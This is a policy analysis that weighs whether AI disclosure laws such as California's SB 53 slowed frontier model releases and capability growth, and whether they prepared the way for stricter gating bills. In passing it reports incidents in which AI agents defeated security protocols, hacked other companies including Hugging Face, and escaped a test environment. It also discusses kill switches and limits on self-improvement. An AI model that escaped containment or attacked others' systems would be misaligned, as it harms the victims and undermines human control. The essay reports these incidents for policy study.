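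The table lists the general-purpose models that the two companies presented as their most capable when releasing them to ordinary customers. It leaves out coding models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and models offered only to selected partners, such as Mythos. The dates come from the companies' announcements. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give 9 November 2026 for Fable 5.2. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a feed of OpenAI's notices, gives 18 November for GPT-6.2 Astra.

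| OpenAI | Days since previous | Anthropic | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 48 | Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 113 | Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 97 | Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 29 | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 56 |
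| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 84 | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 49 | Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | 77 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 56 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 November 2026 | 76 | Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 69 |

Google DeepMind's launches over the same period include Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and, later that year, Gemini 4. The gaps between these launches are hard to measure because Google often releases a preview long before the finished version. For example, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and the finished version in June.

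For OpenAI and Anthropic, eight gaps ended before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026: 29, 48, 55, 56, 75, 87, 97 and 113 days. Their median is 65.5 days. Ten gaps ended afterwards: 49, 54, 56, 69, 70, 73, 76, 77, 84 and 84 days. Their median is 71.5 days.

The apparent slowdown of six days depends on counting the wait for Opus 4.6 towards 2026. Anthropic released the model five weeks into that year, and slightly more than half of the wait fell in 2025. If each gap counts towards the period in which most of it fell, the slowdown becomes a small speed-up. The same reversal occurs at the two European dates.

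| Dividing date | Median gap before and after, by when the gap ended | Median gap before and after, by where most of it fell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025, EU duties begin | 67.5 and 71.5 days (2 and 16 gaps) | 81 and 69.5 days (4 and 14 gaps) |
| 1 January 2026, SB 53 takes effect | 65.5 and 71.5 days (8 and 10 gaps) | 73 and 70 days (9 and 9 gaps) |
| 2 August 2026, EU enforcement begins | 71.5 and 72.5 days (14 and 4 gaps) | 73 and 69 days (15 and 3 gaps) |

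Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 during the 54 days between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Including it would change each of these medians by at most two days, whatever its exact release date.

The launches of August 2025 are better evidence than the medians. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 three days after the European duties began, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after that. If the companies had launched a week earlier, they would have had until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. Neither company seems to have thought the duties were worth rushing to avoid, though the models may not have been ready sooner and enforcement was still a year away.

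### How fast capabilities improved

A count of releases treats a minor upgrade the same as a breakthrough. METR measures the size of the improvement with what it calls a time horizon. It gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. In its simplest form the curve is

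chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete, not how long it can work unattended.

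Before the laws took effect, time horizons were doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The post was written in August 2025, so nearly all of its data predate even the earliest European duties. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, that November. Horizons grow about sevenfold in a year at the January rate and tenfold at the November rate.

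The acceleration is less certain than it appears from those figures. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, barely faster than the pace of 2025. This calculation is cruder, and it compares results from two different sets of tasks, because METR added harder ones after finding that its old set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, but the pace did not fall on either calculation.

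Each doubling may not be an equal step either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this mostly makes progress in earlier years look faster than it was. If anything, the doubling times understate progress since the laws took effect.

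METR's time horizons also cover a narrow kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Progress on everyday research may therefore be slower than on METR's tasks, but without comparable figures from before the laws, we can't tell whether it has slowed.

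METR also found, using a different measure, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The measure was Anthropic's own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly that number rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly it rose over the following year. The comparison included unreleased models, so it reflects the pace of development inside a laboratory more closely than any public measure does.

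Mowshowitz gives METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and a central estimate of about 1.9 from the index. He adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the trend. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart preferred to combine the jump with a faster pace. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well, and it still implies that Anthropic sped up.

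The faster year began in October 2025, days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Almost nobody believes that California's law nearly doubled the speed of AI development, as a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. If progress had slowed instead, the comparison would have been no better as evidence that the law was the cause.

### What interrupted the laboratories in 2026

Several models reached the public late in 2026, or disappeared for a time, and none of the known causes was a disclosure law.

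| Interruption | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations | April to 9 June, about two months | Anthropic's fear that the model would help attackers |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July, 19 days | An export-control directive from the US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days | A request from the US government |
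| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Several weeks in August | The Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's own safety framework |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Announced by the end of November | Anthropic's own decision |

Anthropic said in April that it would offer Mythos's abilities to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. It did so two months later with Fable 5, which passes questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. SB 53 didn't force the wait, because the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

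The export-control directive came from a different branch of law and took effect three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Officials did not need a public document to learn about the model, because its maker was advertising what it could do.

The delay to GPT-5.6 is the most interesting case of disclosure slowing AI indirectly, but OpenAI made that disclosure under its arrangements with the federal government, before the law would have required a transparency report. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and officials then asked for a limited start. Those officials had just forced a competitor's models off the market. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* noted that the GPT-5.6 models were the first frontier models to launch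 since then. A request from those officials carried more weight than anything California's Office of Emergency Services could send.

OpenAI also seems to have lost little research time during the wait. It kept testing the model with partners, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying the company made "many changes" after talking to the administration. Astra was out eight weeks after the full release.

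Of the five interruptions, only the last two are known to have reached into training. In both, the company chose to slow down.

### Why a before-and-after comparison could miss an effect

The laws may still have made development slower than it would have been without them. Eighteen gaps between releases are too few to detect a small change, especially when they range from 29 to 113 days.

The companies also began complying before they had to. The large laboratories were publishing safety policies well before SB 53, and several had signed the European code by August 2025. If frameworks and risk assessments slow a laboratory down, they were already doing so in the "before" period, and comparing the two periods would hide the effect. Any effect could also take a long time to appear, because developers did much of the training for the models they released in early 2026 before SB 53 took effect.

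Counting releases by version name is partly subjective. If GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, counted as a flagship, OpenAI's 84-day gap would split into gaps of 56 and 28 days. OpenAI then changed its naming with GPT-5.6, so the number now identifies a generation, and Sol, Terra and Luna identify tiers that can advance separately. Tiers don't reliably indicate quality either. Anthropic sells Fable as the more expensive line, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at many tasks.

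AI's growing role in AI research is a bigger problem, because it could swamp any effect of the laws. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting if AI has doubled the company's overall pace. Her argument goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
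2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so the researchers need to get through four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, and she calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve times.

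Even if New York's paperwork took 2.8% of senior researchers' time, the upper limit for its first year, the same square root implies that discovery would slow by only about 1.4%. Nobody could detect a slowdown that small in data in which researchers' output may have risen tenfold.

A comparison group would help, as it did in the study of American mines. But every leading American developer sells its models in both California and Europe, so the laws cover all of them. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group, since American chip controls limit their computing power and their own government regulates them. Smaller American companies avoid the heaviest duties, but they lack the money to train models at the frontier.

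The tests also add noise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That margin is small when the question is whether AI is improving quickly, but it could hide the effect of a law that slowed progress by 5%. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of programming and mathematics but found no acceleration on a fourth. It cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure, so it might have missed a real change.

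### How large a slowdown the record allows

The average gap between flagship releases was 70 days before SB 53 took effect and 69 days afterwards. Because there are so few gaps, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 25 days shorter to 23 days longer. The release dates can therefore rule out a delay of two months per release, but not a delay of two weeks.

Whether, and by how much, the laws slowed development itself depends on how fast AI would have improved without them. If a laboratory's pace would have risen to 2.5 times its earlier level but rose only to 1.9 times, the laws made it 24% slower than it would have been, because 1.9 is 76% of 2.5. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, using METR's central estimate for Anthropic and the bottom of its range.

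| Anthropic's pace without the laws, compared with before October 2025 | Slowdown if the actual pace was 1.9 times | Slowdown if the actual pace was 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | 35% |
| 2.5 times | 24% | 48% |
| 3 times | 37% | 57% |

The large slowdowns in the table would mean that the laws prevented a remarkable amount of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic matched or beat that forecast even at the bottom of METR's range. Anyone who thinks the laws halved Anthropic's pace must also believe that it would otherwise have reached 3.8 times the old rate, or 2.6 times at the bottom of the range, and that hardly anyone predicted this.

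A slowdown of 10% is much harder to rule out. Without it, Anthropic's pace would have been 2.1 times the old rate instead of 1.9, a difference well within METR's uncertainty. Over a year, the company would lose about five weeks of progress.

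## Whether disclosure laws prepare the ground for laws that do slow development

On 7 December 2026, fourteen months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California legislators introduced bills that would limit how fast the largest laboratories can develop AI. This timing would fit a pattern in which a state first requires disclosure, then uses the information to write stricter rules. But incidents at the laboratories could have led to the same bills without SB 53, and New York dropped a stricter rule when it adopted SB 53's approach.

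### From SB 53 to the bills of December 2026

California's legislature passed a gating bill, SB 1047, before it passed a disclosure law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and CalMatters described the later disclosure law, SB 53, as a scaled-down version of it. New York adopted most of SB 53's text in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July, adding outside audits.

Webster (2026) reported on 18 June that two California legislators were already promoting standards for independent assessments of AI (*California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). Newsom signed both their bills in September. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review models for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

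On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These duties would cost more than reporting because monitoring takes a lot of computing power. But the legislature had only days left in its session, and SB 53 had not changed by December.

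Newsom took up the subject on 18 September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave a state agency two months to advise him on four possible changes:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the large laboratories;
- having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover cases like those of the summer.

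The agency's recommendations of 18 November covered these subjects and added a power, not listed in the order, to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

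### Which parts of the new bills are gates

According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session. They include Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53, and Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would let the state directly limit the pace of development. The legislature has yet to debate or amend either bill.

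| Provision | Bill | Class | What would have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release | AB 1 | Gate | Internal use and release, until the developer finishes the assessment |
| Obey emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services | AB 1 | Gating power held in reserve | Whatever the order covers, including training |
| Admit evaluators assigned by the state | AB 1 | Audit | Nothing |
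| Report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | AB 1 | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Stay within a limit on computing power used to build more capable systems | SB 27 | Gate | Research and training beyond the limit |
| Delay or limit internal use of models that automate AI research, if the office requires it | SB 27 | Gating power held in reserve | AI research that relies on the new model |
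| Devote a minimum share of computing power to reducing risk, if the office requires it | SB 27 | Gate in effect | Other work that would push the share below the minimum |
| Publish monthly, independently verified reports on how computing power is divided | SB 27 | Disclosure with an audit | Nothing |

Under AB 1, officials could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or force a company to disclose information about one, according to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says officials could use this power to stop training.

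AB 1's risk assessment would be more like an environmental study under NEPA than SB 53's transparency report is. A developer's own researchers would have to wait for the assessment, and evaluators working inside the company could judge its quality. But the emergency power seems designed for incidents, so officials might not be able to halt a project because its assessment was poor.

SB 27 is much more ambitious. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both bills and calls SB 27 "absolutely a bill that can seriously slow down capabilities progress".

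A rough calculation supports him. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, uses 60% of its computing power for research and development, and the state caps that share at 50%. Larkspur would lose a sixth of its research computing power. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate for Anthropic, discovery would slow by about 9%, or a month's progress a year. That is about six times the upper limit for the effect of New York's paperwork. However, if Larkspur then doubled its total computing power, half of the new total would be two-thirds more than it used for research before the cap. A cap on the share restrains a company much less when it can keep buying chips.

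Delaying internal use could matter more. Suppose each new model lets Larkspur's researchers work 20% faster than the last one, and the state makes them wait 60 days before using it. They would lose about ten days of progress per model. With a new model every 70 days, that comes to about 50 days a year.

Mowshowitz says that SB 11 would go further and impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) probably describes the same measure, which it calls a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

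White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. The state's laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so a bill signed in 2027 would take effect in 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to start it sooner.

### What SB 53 contributed

SB 53 gave legislators a statute to amend. AB 1 keeps SB 53's basic categories, such as frontier developers and critical safety incidents, and would give new powers to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives the incident reports. The published frameworks also show which companies consider themselves covered by the law.

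This probably made the bill easier to write, but California had a complete gating bill in 2024, before SB 53 existed. AB 1 also replaces several of the definitions it inherits. It would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would apply to more companies and cover model development.

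SB 53's annual review and the state's anonymized summary of incident reports can't explain the new bills, because the first of each wasn't due until 1 January 2027. Legislators may have learned something informally from officials who handle the reports, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that enforcement work was revealing new risks. But his lawsuit against OpenAI, the most prominent enforcement action so far, relies on laws older than SB 53.

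SB 53 may have done most to prepare the ground for stricter laws through a gap in its reporting rules. Bauer-Kahan's office argues for AB 1 by pointing out that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Reformers could therefore show legislators a real attack that the law's definition did not clearly cover. Without SB 53, California might have responded to the attack by passing a disclosure law and waiting to see how it worked. Because the state already had one, stricter bills may have come a year or so sooner.

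### What the incidents and the laboratories contributed

In his September order, Newsom describes SB 53 as a baseline and explains why he acted. He points to apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI and to agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies. He says these revelations led many Americans and some company leaders to call on the industry to pace development. The order doesn't cite anything a developer had disclosed under SB 53.

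Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown requirement, so he needed to explain why he later wanted one, and he may not have given his real reasons. But the timing supports his account. Large companies had attacked the bill's requirements as "technically infeasible", and eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that the expert report Newsom commissioned after his veto didn't mention a kill switch. He asked for advice on one fifteen months after that report came out, and two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

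Illinois had already enacted its audit requirement, and California's two verification bills were advancing, before the public knew about OpenAI's part in the attack. SB 53's filings don't seem to have inspired this move towards audits either. In the California State Senate's *Inside Newsom's AI panel report*, Senator Jerry McNerney connected his planned bills to the expert report's call for third-party assessments. The expert report also influenced SB 53, so the disclosure law and the later audit laws partly share a cause.

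People inside the laboratories then made stricter rules easier to defend. In late July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow the race. Axios later reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The Next Web quotes a Google DeepMind employee who had signed the July letter and still wanted government intervention after OpenAI's pause. The employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" and argued that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off.

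These calls undercut the old objection that regulators were imposing limits AI developers considered unnecessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, so it helped to hear it from OpenAI. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 27, said his conversations with AI companies showed how "terrified" they were of AI's current trajectory. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind praised the December bills, though one OpenAI employee had doubts about SB 27's proportional computing caps. These employees were giving personal views, and their employers may still oppose the bills.

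The hack and the calls for a slower pace probably led to different provisions. An escape from a test environment is an obvious reason to require containment, faster incident reports and an emergency stop, but a less obvious reason to ration computing power. The proposal to limit self-improvement appeared in November, after METR published evidence that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. SB 27's delay on internal deployment also resembles Amodei's November proposal to make laboratories wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one. SB 53 contains nothing similar, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Becker copied Amodei's proposal.

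Congress provides a rough comparison because it had no frontier disclosure law to build on. By mid-September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a pact senators were considering, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). On 23 September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

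Congress began discussing gates within two months of the hack, without having passed a disclosure law. This suggests that alarming events can lead to proposals for gates even in a jurisdiction with no disclosure law of its own, although federal negotiators knew about SB 53 and it may have influenced them.

Lawmakers did act on disclosures, but mostly on ones that companies or victims had made voluntarily. Bui found that states had probably used data from the Toxics Release Inventory to write stricter pollution rules. AI incident reports might have the same effect if the law required companies to report the incidents that worry people, but SB 53 defined incidents too narrowly to test this in 2026.

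### Disclosure in place of a stricter law

Disclosure laws could also delay stricter rules by letting legislators tell worried voters that they have acted. Companies can then argue that the state should give the law time to work. This argument is especially persuasive when the first official summaries are a year or more away, as they were under SB 53.

New York is the clearest example of disclosure rules replacing restrictions on models. When the state dropped the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models, SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a ready-made alternative that another large state had already adopted and the industry could accept. SB 53's spread to New York therefore came with the loss of a ban, and an assessment of its influence should include both.

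California made a similar exchange when it passed SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Whether disclosure laws delayed stricter ones in either state depends on what the governors would have done otherwise. Given Newsom's earlier veto, the likely alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was no law at all. Hochul might also have vetoed the original RAISE Act if she had been unable to amend it. In that case, New York lost little by settling for disclosure, because the ban would never have taken effect. But the ban had passed both houses, so disclosure is more likely to have replaced a stricter law there than in California.

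The December bills are evidence against a lasting substitution effect in California. Newsom already had a disclosure law that he called nation-leading, yet he asked for much stricter rules less than a year after it took effect. But a proposed gate may not become law. SB 1047 got no further than the governor's desk, and AB 1 and SB 27 have only just been introduced.

### How federal law could stop the states

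Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A federal transparency law that set a ceiling could override AB 1 and SB 27 even if California had passed both.

On 1 July 2016, Vermont began requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Less than a month later, a national disclosure law overrode Vermont's and allowed companies to use a scannable code instead of words on the packet.

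President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to push AI law in this direction. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states, and called for legislation to replace conflicting state rules with a national framework. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and all three states went ahead with theirs.

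OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism," shows how a disclosure law could become the national limit. Under this strategy, states pass compatible laws on core protections while Congress argues, and those protections eventually become a national standard. If Congress had acted in early 2026, when three states were settling on much the same text, that standard might have looked like SB 53. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

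By August, however, OpenAI wanted more than disclosure at the federal level too. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety standards and said the law should include a way to pause development. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

Even so, development could be faster under the exchange than under the California bills. A federal power to block a model's release wouldn't stop a developer from using that model to build its successor, a step SB 27 would let California delay. The result would depend on whether the federal law covered internal deployment and how broadly it overrode state rules.

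In November, Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". The day after he released them, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced another federal plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). White wrote in December that Congress seemed unable to compromise on AI safety, so California may have time to pass its bills first. A later federal law could still override them.

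### Evidence that would tell a stepping stone from a substitute

AB 1 or SB 27 might pass because of the hack and the laboratories' warnings alone, so passage would not show that SB 53 had prepared the ground. Stronger evidence would be legislators relying on information they could have obtained only through SB 53. For example, a quarterly summary might reveal that a developer was using a dangerous model internally without adequate safeguards, and a committee might then cite this as the reason for a gate. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders might learn of this only from a hearing or an official's testimony.

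Comparing states could also help. If disclosure laws make gates more likely, California, New York and Illinois should adopt gates sooner after the same incidents than similar states without disclosure laws. But these three states were already more willing to regulate AI, and California is home to many of the companies, so the comparison would have to account for both differences.

The amendments to AB 1 may provide the earliest evidence. If they weaken the bill as amendments weakened the RAISE Act, it could keep the faster incident reports and embedded evaluators but lose the assessment before internal use and the emergency orders. Disclosure would look most like a substitute for stricter rules if legislators justified those cuts by saying that SB 53's reports, with better auditing, were enough.
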